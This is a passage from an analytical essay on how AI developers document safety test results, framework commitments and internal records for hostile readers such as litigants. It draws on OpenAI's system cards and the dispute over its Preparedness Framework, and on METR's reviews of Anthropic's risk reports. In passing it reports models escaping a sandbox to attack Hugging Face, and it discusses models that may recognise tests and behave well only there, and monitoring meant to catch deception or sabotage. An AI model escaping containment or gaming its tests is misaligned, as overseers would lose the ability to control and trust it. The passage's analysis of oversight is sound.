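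Under the settlement, Pieces must clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, as Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains. The agreement lasts five years, and the company told HIPAA Journal that it concerned only the hallucination rate. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces denies any wrongdoing, stands by its rate and says the settlement was not financial. So nobody has proved that the rate was wrong. But Texas relied on a general consumer protection law, as Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* notes, and every US state has a similar law. A developer that publishes an error rate can easily define it before an attorney general requires it.

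### What to report with a score

Someone who wants to check a score needs to know:

- The exact version of the model and its configuration, including any instructions, tools and safeguards. In one of its biology tests, OpenAI compared its own models with three Chinese ones, and noted in the gpt-oss card that only its own could browse the web. Without the note, the comparison would have been misleading.
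- The number of test cases and their source. Questions taken at random from real users support different conclusions from questions that staff made up.
- The number of turns in each conversation, and whether the score counts single answers or whole conversations.
- Who or what graded the answers, and how well the grader agreed with qualified people.
- The uncertainty, given as a range.
- The conditions under which the model failed, such as a language, a topic or a late stage of the conversation. An average can hide these, as Northpointe's accuracy figures for COMPAS did.
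- Relevant tests that the developer did not run, and why. Outside experts made 22 recommendations about how OpenAI had tested whether attackers could retrain gpt-oss. OpenAI acted on 11 of them and listed the three urgent ones it hadn't adopted.

A grader's rate of agreement with human experts can exaggerate how well it works. If 1% of answers are unsafe, a grader that approves everything will agree with the experts 99% of the time. Developers should therefore report separately how many unsafe answers the grader caught and how many safe answers it rejected.

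McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a more detailed checklist, with 28 criteria in six groups. The criteria include a test's relevance to a real threat, how the testers built and graded it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, and how well people do on the same questions. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because developers often gave outsiders too little information to judge a test's quality. They give examples of good reporting and expect to update the standard as testing improves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers only tests of chemical and biological dangers, but most of it would suit a self-harm test just as well. Because it is a standard for reporting, a developer could meet all 28 criteria and still have run a poor test.

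*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on examples of the test material and on the exact conditions under which the models answered. The developers wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison measures what they disclosed without being asked. Some developers share much more about their tests with particular outside organisations, such as national AI safety institutes.

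Reporting can be uneven even within one document. In the gpt-oss card, OpenAI gives the number of questions in its virology test (350), their source (the nonprofit SecureBio) and the average human score (40%). For a test on fixing laboratory protocols, it reports 108 questions, which 19 scientists with PhDs had tried. In the section with the self-harm scores, it doesn't give the number of conversations, a range of uncertainty, or any measure of whether its grader, a language model, agreed with clinicians. This may reflect how much more attention safety researchers pay to biological weapons, but the families suing OpenAI care about the self-harm scores.

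When a report omits an evaluation's sample size, readers can sometimes work out a minimum from the scores. In the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI gives five models' scores on requests for self-harm instructions: 97.9%, 95.0%, 85.8%, 94.3% and 95.0%. If every conversation counts once, the smallest test that could produce all five scores has 141 conversations. On a test of that size, the difference between 94.3% and 95.0% is a single conversation. By the same method, the test on which GPT-4o scored 73.5% had at least 355 conversations. With 355, GPT-4o's failure rate on similar conversations would probably be between 22% and 31%, so chance can't explain the drop from 100%. An opposing expert could do these calculations in an afternoon and then ask OpenAI's witness for the actual sample sizes.

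Documentation should give version numbers for tests as well as models. In its October 2025 addendum, OpenAI gives the default ChatGPT model of 15 August a score of 80.5% on self-harm instructions, and the model of 3 October 89.0%. In the GPT-5.1 card, the same two models score 85.8% and 94.3%, so the failure rate for the same October model falls from 11.0% to 5.7%. OpenAI may well have revised the test, because several categories have different names in the later table. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI warns that scores for older models come from their latest versions and may vary slightly from those published at launch. This warning is useful, but it doesn't obviously explain a five-point change for models identified by date. Version numbers for the tests would have shown readers whether they could compare the scores.

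### What a perfect score can't rule out

Suppose a chatbot gives no unsafe answers to 200 test prompts. Its true failure rate could be zero, but it could also have been lucky. If the chance of failure on each prompt is p, the chance of passing all 200 is (1 − p)^200. To find the highest failure rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^200 = 0.05

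p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

A chatbot that fails on 1.5% of prompts would still get a perfect score on a 200-prompt test about one time in 20. When a test finds no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of prompts.

| Prompts with no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures per million similar prompts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
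| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The last row has the rate Pieces advertised. To support it at this level of confidence, someone would have to check about 300,000 outputs (whatever Pieces counts as an output) and find no severe errors. If they found one, they would need to check many more.

The formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the kind the developer is making a claim about, and that each gives new information. Test sets often don't meet these assumptions. If the 200 prompts are really 20 questions in ten wordings each, and the chatbot treats every wording alike, the developer has tested only 20 things, and the limit rises from 1.5% to about 14%. Graders also make mistakes, and one that misses a fifth of unsafe answers raises the 1.5% limit to about 1.9%.

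Rounding can turn a good score into a perfect one. Most of OpenAI's scores in the GPT-4o card have no more than two decimal places, so a model that scored "1.0" could have failed up to about one time in 200. A developer can avoid this by printing the count, such as "200 of 200", instead of the rounded score.

### From single answers to long conversations

Most of the people in these lawsuits did not send one message and leave. If a chatbot has a failure rate of q on each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a conversation of k turns is:

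1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.5% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. A model that gives a safe answer 99.5% of the time could fail in about two out of five conversations of that length. A perfect score on 200 single prompts is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5% per turn, which would mean a failure in 78% of conversations with 100 turns.

These calculations assume that turns in a conversation are independent, which they rarely are. Turns share a user and a subject, and the model reads its earlier answers before writing the next one, so failures can cluster. If a tenth of conversations are about a subject on which the chatbot fails 5% of the time, and it never fails on anything else, its average failure rate is still 0.5% per turn. But only about 10% of 100-turn conversations contain a failure, so the formula greatly overstates the number of people affected.

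The formula can also greatly underestimate failures. OpenAI's blog post describes safeguards that work well early in a conversation and less well later, and a test made of single messages measures only the beginning. Suppose a chatbot fails on 0.1% of turns in the first half of a 100-turn conversation and on 2% in the second half. A developer that put only the 0.1% into the formula would expect failures in about 10% of conversations, but the true figure would be 65%. Users can raise the failure rate further by rewording a request each time the chatbot refuses.

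The size and even the direction of the error depend on how the model behaves in long conversations, so a better formula can't correct for all this. The developer has to test whole conversations and count how many contain a failure. This takes more work, since 300 conversations of 100 turns need 30,000 replies, but a second model can play the user. OpenAI added a test with simulated adversarial users for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Simulated users may give up sooner than real ones or write more clearly, so a developer should publish, or at least describe, the instructions it gave them.

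### Rewriting "100% safe"

Suppose the developer of the invented drug-dose chatbot wants to write "In testing, our chatbot was 100% safe." The only evidence is that it answered 200 single questions without recommending more than the maximum dose of any drug. "Safe" is much too broad for that, because a dose can be below the maximum and still be wrong for the patient. After running some longer tests, the developer might write:

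> We tested version 3 of the chatbot in May 2026, with the same instructions and dose-checking software that users get. Two pharmacists wrote 200 single questions, and the chatbot never recommended more than the maximum dose. This result can't rule out a failure rate of up to 1.5% on similar questions. We also ran 300 conversations of 100 turns, in which another model played the patient. In 24 of them (8%, with a 95% range of 5% to 12%), the chatbot recommended more than the maximum dose at least once. In 19 of the 24, the first failure came after turn 60, and 15 involved liquid medicines for children. We wrote these conversations to be difficult, so 8% is not an estimate for ordinary use. A language model graded the answers. In a separate check, it caught 46 of 50 answers that pharmacists had judged unsafe, so we have probably missed a few failures. We first ran the long test on 11 May 2026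 and have not run it on versions 1 or 2. We have not tested languages other than English or photographs of prescriptions.

From these three paragraphs, parents can learn to be careful with liquid medicines, and a hospital can decide to limit the length of conversations. The developer should still expect journalists and others to quote only parts of the text, so each number needs its main limitation in the same sentence or the next one. A one-line summary could be "no excessive doses in 200 single questions, but at least one excessive dose in 24 of 300 difficult long conversations". The marketing department should know that quoting only the first half would be misleading.

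The date of the first long test may be the most useful detail for the developer. If someone followed a wrong dose in March, the date supports the developer's claim that it did not yet have this result. The date would be equally useful to someone who followed a wrong dose in June, as evidence that the developer had the result by then.

### Whether a harder test punishes the developer

OpenAI wrote a more realistic test and published a bad result, 73.5%, which then appeared in a lawsuit over a death. A rival that had tested its model only on single messages would have had no such result to publish, and would look safer in a table of headline scores. Developers could reasonably conclude that they should keep using easy tests, or run hard ones and not publish the results.

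A lawyer can quote the 73.5% and leave out the sentence about difficult cases, and careful wording can't prevent that. But the Raines' main complaint about testing is that OpenAI had not tested GPT-4o in long conversations when it released the model. They use the later score to show what an earlier test might have found. A developer that never runs the harder test is open to the same accusation. An opposing expert with access to the model could also run the test, and the developer would then first see the result in the other side's report.

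Much of the damage to OpenAI also came from the earlier perfect score, because the Raines could write about an "illusion" only by contrasting that 100% with the later 73.5%. If OpenAI had stated in 2024 that the 100% covered only single messages and that it had no result for long conversations, the second score would have supplied a result that OpenAI had already said was missing. The Raines could still have used it as evidence that the model was unsafe, but it would have been much weaker evidence of concealment.

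The lawsuit does not seem to have deterred OpenAI from hard tests. Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published two new ones in its addendum. The August model had scored 27.3% on conversations in which users showed signs of psychosis, delusions or mania, and 50.7% on unhealthy emotional dependence, both far worse than the score in the Raines' complaint. OpenAI listed these results next to the October model's scores of 92.6% and 97.6%, and noted that neither test had existed when it launched the August model.

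OpenAI has published results that got worse, as well as failures it had already fixed. In the GPT-5.1 card, the new instant model scores 88.3% on the mental health test, compared with 94.4% for the October model it followed. The company was still publishing deliberately difficult tests when it released GPT-5.4 Thinking.

But this is one company, already under intense scrutiny, so we can't infer from its conduct how many tests other developers decided not to run. Users of the August model also didn't learn until late October how badly it did in these conversations, and a future plaintiff could compare dates like these.

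A shared test would help more than asking each developer to volunteer unflattering scores. If a standards body or regulator required every large developer to run the same long conversations, a developer's 73.5% would appear next to its rivals' scores instead of its own 100%. The body would have to replace the conversations regularly so that developers don't learn to pass them. It should not base them mainly on one company's known failures, which would make that company's model look worse than the rest. Until then, a developer can provide some context by running the harder test on its older models and on openly available models from other companies. It should also report the older, easier test alongside the new one for at least one release and explain the change in a sentence.

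## Documenting risk management and safety commitments

Some test results require a developer to act. For example, a developer might promise in its safety framework that a model capable of automating cyberattacks will get extra safeguards before staff use it widely. Once a model reaches that level, adversarial readers can compare the promise with what the developer did. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made this comparison for OpenAI in February 2026, and the resulting argument was about a single line in a table.

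### The line that OpenAI called ambiguous

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A High model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The framework lists four requirements for such models, and the third reads:

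> Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment … for large-scale internal deployment

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without these safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the line, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). But OpenAI had already conceded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that the wording "is ambiguous" and could suggest that every High cybersecurity model needs the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant the requirement to cover only models that also have "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

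OpenAI can point to the next column of the same table, which describes the risk that a model could get past sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. If the safeguards exist to prevent that risk, a model without autonomy doesn't need them. But the requirement itself doesn't mention autonomy, although it states another condition, about large-scale internal deployment. A separate entry on long-range autonomy also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is High in any category, so on OpenAI's reading the disputed line adds little.

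Outsiders had interpreted the line as the Midas Project did long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from April 2025, noted that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told his followers that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project's reading is probably the more natural one, though OpenAI's fits the table's purpose.

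The choice between them may matter less than the evidence about autonomy. The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments that could justify a model's safeguards against misalignment, so OpenAI might have met even the stricter requirement with a report showing that GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't autonomous enough to be dangerous. But OpenAI admits in the system card that it has no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also says that its monitoring of internal use, which reviews activity afterwards, would not be adequate for such a report.

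An opposing expert could also cite the same card, where OpenAI writes that the model's performance in simulated networks suggests "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, a US government testing centre, saw the model make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. In OpenAI's favour, the model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

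OpenAI also used two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. A developer that uses both standards in one document should explain why. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, added to the confusion on the day of the release by posting that the model was the first that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), whereas the card says there was no definitive evidence that it did.

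The dispute has had no clear public resolution. California's Attorney General wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. In July, other OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, an incident close to the risk the table describes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, disclosed that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools, and promised to revise the framework. In November, the state sued over the attack, and the caption of the Attorney General's complaint cited the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute, not SB 53.

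### Why the wording has legal weight

Before 2026, a developer that broke its own framework mainly risked embarrassment, unless it had also misled customers or investors. SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their frameworks and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are implementing or complying with them. It also bars all frontier developers from making such statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

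If the Midas Project is right about the line, OpenAI could face one allegation that it didn't apply the safeguards and another that it misled people by saying it had complied. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied with SB 53 and similar laws. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An ambiguous framework helps this defence at first, because a company can more easily show that its reading was reasonable. The defence weakens once the company knows that readers interpret the words differently. As in the rulings on half-truths, what people would understand matters as well as what the author meant. A developer should record which reading it relied on, and why, before it announces that it has complied.

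Frameworks also matter because SB 53 gives outsiders little else. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report incidents to the state only if someone dies or is injured, or if the harm is catastrophic. The July attack didn't qualify. But SB 53 does require each framework to address risks from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that models get around oversight, so every large developer's framework needs a line on the same subject as OpenAI's.

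### The parts of a commitment that someone can check

Readers need seven pieces of information to tell whether a developer has kept a promise. The table shows which of these appear in OpenAI's disputed line and which appear in the rest of its framework.

| Part | What the reader needs to know | What OpenAI's framework provides |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When does the duty begin? | High cybersecurity capability and "large-scale" internal deployment, with no number of users |
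| Measure | Which test or count decides this? | A general definition of High, but no threshold for long-range autonomy |
| Responsible person | Who must act? | An internal safety group advises, and OpenAI's leadership decides |
| Required action | What exactly must they do? | Meet a "High standard", with examples that OpenAI says are not a definitive checklist |
| Deadline | By when? | Before deployment, by implication |
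| Permitted exceptions | When may the developer do less? | When a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| Announcement | How will outsiders learn of a departure? | OpenAI will acknowledge its use of that exception, but doesn't promise to publish violations |

The exception for rivals is fairly well written. OpenAI must confirm that the rival has acted, judge that lowering its own safeguards won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, say publicly that it is lowering them, and stay more protective than the rival. But the exception sets no deadline for the public statement, so OpenAI could make it a year later and still comply. For violations, the framework commits OpenAI only to tracking and investigating reports and taking "appropriate and proportional" action.

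Here is how a developer might rewrite the disputed line, with invented figures:

> This rule applies to any model that passes all three cybersecurity tests in Annex 1, whether or not it has long-range autonomy, and even if we doubt that it could carry out a real attack. Before more than 50 employees can use the model, the head of safety must sign a report showing that our monitoring blocked at least 95 of 100 attempts at sabotage in the test in Annex 2. Until then, up to 50 employees may use it for safety testing, for no more than 30 days. If we break this rule, we will withdraw the model from staff within 24 hours of finding out. Within 14 days we will publish the model's name, the dates and the reason on this page.

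The developer could express what OpenAI says it meant by replacing the second sentence with "It applies only to models that complete at least 5 of the 50 day-long tasks in Annex 3." This promise is weaker but just as easy to check. It also covers the case where no good test of autonomy exists, because the developer has to write one before it can use the sentence.

The verbs in a safety commitment need as much care as the numbers. In August OpenAI described a new procedure for serious alerts about its models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they "are expected to pause the activity". The procedure has a trigger, a deadline, an action and named teams, but "expected" doesn't strictly require a team to pause. "Must pause" would turn a description of good practice into a promise. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*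 (Coggins, Saeri et al., 2025) applies a similar test to that whole framework, separating what it requires from what it only encourages or allows.

Another of the framework's promises may be even harder to check. If a model reaches the top level, "Critical", OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. It had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it put its largest planned run on hold, but some work on Astra continued under stricter security. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. None of this necessarily broke the promise, because OpenAI may have specified the standards before it resumed work. But a reader can't be sure whether "halt" covers every experiment, or whether it applies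 when OpenAI suspects that a model is Critical or only when it confirms the rating.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Whether a framework's duties apply often depends on how dangerous the developer thinks its models are. Anthropic explains its view in its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which breaks the argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims. This makes it easier for critics to identify exactly what they dispute. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report is 186 pages long and raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

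The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They had access to the internal version of the report and based their review on that document alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

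Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, more because of the models' limited capabilities than because of the safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. These judgements are compatible, because even a correct rating of "low" gives readers very little information if the same methods would have produced it for a more dangerous model.

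The numbered claims suggest where such an argument could fail. Anthropic's third claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that the company doesn't know about. Four smaller claims support it, drawing on earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the training process and tests of alignment. Each is worded more weakly, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness.

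Suppose a developer starts with a 20% chance that a model is misaligned (odds of 1 to 4), and each of four pieces of evidence halves the odds. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 64, or about 1.5%. If one hidden fault could produce all four results, such as a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them, the evidence may halve the odds only once, to 1 to 8, or about 11%. A risk report should therefore state which claims depend on the same assumption, and what the conclusion would be without that assumption.

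The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for removing them, since examples of failed monitoring could help someone evade it. But redactions that remove mostly bad news can make an otherwise honest report misleading.

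Readers can't tell from a description of redactions like the one SB 53 requires whether the missing material would make them more worried or less. The developer could fix this by adding a sentence such as "We removed examples of failures in our monitoring, and they make the monitoring look weaker than this version suggests." An outside reviewer with access to both versions could confirm that sentence without revealing the examples.

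METR got more access for its next assessment but couldn't publish as much. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers by revealing confidential information. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and say whether a finding relied on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but they know which conclusions depend on it.

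In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's earlier review (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. METR published the original and an updated version of that earlier review, explained the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

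### Safety cases that set out to persuade

The same weaknesses appear in industries with much more experience of writing about risk. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier.

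Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, explained in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) why the safety case had missed the danger. Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, so the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", yet gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He suggested calling these documents "risk cases" and wanted them to be short and easy to understand.

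The engineer Nancy Leveson argued more broadly in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to explain away anything else. She recommended that they try to show that it is unsafe. She also found little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod's was badly made, and that Haddon-Cave wanted to reform the practice, not abolish it. But an AI developer with a release date is under at least as much pressure to reach a favourable conclusion.

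Writers can resist this pressure by including the case against their conclusion in the document. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University developed a method called eliminative argumentation, in which the writer lists every reason to doubt a claim and becomes more confident only after ruling them out. A doubt can concern the claim, the evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. The developer of the invented drug-dose chatbot might claim that its software protects users from excessive doses because it checks every answer.

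| Doubt | What it attacks | What the developer found | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive doses still reach users | The claim | With the software running, 24 of 300 difficult long conversations contained one | Open |
| The software skips some answers | The evidence | An auditor found 6 unchecked answers in 200. After a repair, we found none in 500 | Resolved, down to a rate of about 0.6% |
| The software doesn't recognise doses written in words | The step from evidence to claim | It missed 11 of 40 such doses | Open, with a repair due by 1 September 2026 |

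With two of the three doubts still open, the developer can't honestly say that the software "protects users", but could say that it catches some excessive doses. A plaintiff could quote the open doubts, but would have trouble arguing that the developer hid them. One weakness of the method is that a writer can fill the table with doubts that are easy to resolve, so an outsider should be able to add others. The developer should also put the number of open doubts on the first page, where the Nimrod's customer would have seen it.

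Anthropic does some of this in its August report. It lists four limitations of the misalignment argument, including that models might have "stronger covert capabilities than we believe", which challenges the argument's first claim. It also includes a review of the risk assessment written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. That review may contain useful criticism, but a hostile lawyer would point out that Claude is among the models being assessed. Zvi Mowshowitz often criticizes AI companies, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he credits Anthropic for disclosing alarming facts that it could have left out, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

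OpenAI wants to move in the same direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and sensibly acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Readers may assume that a document called a safety case meets the standards of those industries, so the developer should state which of those standards the document doesn't meet.

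### Changing a published promise

Developers have to revise their frameworks as models and tests change. SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 to pause training if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped this as a unilateral commitment, which is the most controversial revision by any developer so far.

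Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic also argued that the least careful developers could set the pace, that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that some safeguards would need government action. In the new policy, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

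Critics saw the change as a retreat. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic's reasons are serious, since a pause by one company might achieve little. But it had rivals in 2023 too, so a reader could fairly ask why it made the promise. Part of the answer is that, since 2024, a footnote in the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival reached a dangerous capability first. An exception that important should appear next to the promise.

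The replacement is harder to check. *TIME* reported that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Both conditions depend on the leaders' beliefs, and neither has a measure. An outsider who sees no delay can't tell whether the company broke its commitment or its leaders decided it wasn't ahead.

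The timing of a revision can also raise suspicion. OpenAI explained what its disputed line meant in the system card for the model that the explanation excused. The explanation may have been sincere, but it would have been more convincing in the framework a month earlier. Anthropic's August report lists changes to two of its thresholds since the previous report, including the one for automated research, just as its models were approaching dangerous levels. When a developer moves a threshold, it should report the current model's results against both the old and new thresholds, so readers can see whether the change affected any decision.

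Old documents sometimes need correcting even when no promise has changed. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but someone who opens the February report won't see it unless Anthropic has added a note there. Each old version should stay online with a dated link to later corrections, because litigants will want to know what the developer was telling people at a particular time.

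### Whether it is safer to promise nothing

Anthropic drew criticism for withdrawing an unusually demanding promise to pause, a criticism that a rival who had never made such a promise could not face. Similarly, the Midas Project could bring its complaint only because OpenAI had written a requirement down. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, complained to Nolan about "how low the floor SB 53 sets", since the law lets companies choose their own plans. A cautious lawyer might well recommend a plan that says only that the company "will apply appropriate safeguards".

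This advice confuses precise promises with strict ones, but a precise promise can be modest. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating a commitment that was stricter as written than the company says it intended. If OpenAI had stated plainly in the framework that the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, and how it would test for that, the Midas Project could have called the rule too weak but would have had more difficulty alleging a violation. Vague promises are also risky, because a reader may take "appropriate safeguards" to mean more than the developer does, and SB 53 bans misleading statements as well as false ones.

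Developers can also reduce the risk by promising things they control. For example, a developer could promise that a central system will stop a model within a minute of a halt order. That depends mostly on engineering, and an auditor could test it, whereas a promise that models will never escape depends on events outside the developer's control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company can now stop a model this way in 35 seconds. Goals that a developer can't guarantee, such as persuading the whole industry to slow down, should go under a separate heading so that nobody mistakes them for commitments.

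Still, good drafting can't entirely remove the incentive to be vague. A developer that publishes every departure from its rules will look worse than one with no rules to break, at least to people who count violations. The law could make vagueness less attractive by requiring large developers to fill in all seven parts for each commitment, while letting them choose the thresholds. Some would choose very weak thresholds, but readers could then compare one company's limit of 50 users with another's limit of 5,000.

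There may be support for changing the law. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026 it asked California to toughen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That objection should apply less to a requirement about the form of commitments, because SB 53 requires only large developers to publish a framework, and adding a few more details would take them little effort.

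## Keeping internal records candid

A developer can publish its departures from a safety framework only if staff write them down. The most serious objection to writing for adversarial readers is that it will discourage staff from doing so. Engineers who expect a hostile lawyer to read their notes may write fewer of them, or send everything through the legal department in the hope of keeping it secret. The company would then know less about its own models, and users could get hurt because nobody passed on a warning.

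Something like this has already happened in cybersecurity and the car industry, partly because companies were unsure which records they could withhold from an opponent.

### What privilege covers and how companies lose it

US law offers two main protections, neither of which covers the underlying facts. Attorney-client privilege keeps legal advice confidential. Since the Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *Upjohn*, it has also covered what ordinary employees tell company lawyers who need the information. The work-product rule covers documents that a company or its advisers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. It is weaker than the privilege because a judge can order disclosure of factual material if the other side has a substantial need for it and can't reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere.

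A company can fail to get these protections, or lose them, in several ways:

- The document had a business purpose, like an engineer's memo about improving a product.
- The company showed the document to outsiders. Giving a lawyer's memo to an auditor usually ends attorney-client privilege, although work-product protection can survive if the auditor is unlikely to pass the memo to an opponent.
- The company relied on the advice in court. OpenAI ran into a similar problem over its deleted book datasets.
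- The company used the lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud.

The best-known dispute over business purpose followed a data breach at the bank Capital One. The bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton on 20 July 2019, and four days later the bank and the firm signed an agreement with Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers in September. Customers suing the bank asked for the report, and Capital One claimed work-product protection.

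In June 2020, Judge Anthony Trenga of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia rejected the claim in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*. A lawsuit was clearly likely when Mandiant started work, but Capital One also had to show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report if nobody had expected one, and it couldn't. It had already hired Mandiant in January 2019 to provide the same services after any breach, and the July agreement mainly changed who supervised the work. The bank first paid from a budget for "business critical" expenses and later relabelled some payments as legal costs. It also gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, and Trenga took this as further evidence of a business purpose. The customers received the report under a protective order.

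Capital One warned that the decision would encourage companies to stop keeping investigators on contract, or to hire unfamiliar ones after a breach. Trenga replied in a footnote that companies could protect legal work by using different vendors, teams or contracts for it.

The exception for crime and fraud came up in the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta, which accuses the company of misleading the public about its apps' dangers to young people. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court ruled that Meta couldn't use privilege to withhold communications in which its lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings about harm to teenagers. She concluded that the lawyers gave this advice to limit the company's liability. Meta disagreed, called the discussions routine and denied that anyone had deleted research findings.

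Williams decided only whether the District could have the documents, which requires much less evidence than proving fraud at trial. But lawyers at AI companies review system cards too, and they should notice which advice might not be privileged. Telling a colleague "This sentence claims more than the test shows" is ordinary legal advice, but the company could lose its privilege if a lawyer writes "Take out the result about children before someone sues us."

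### Why breach investigators stopped writing reports

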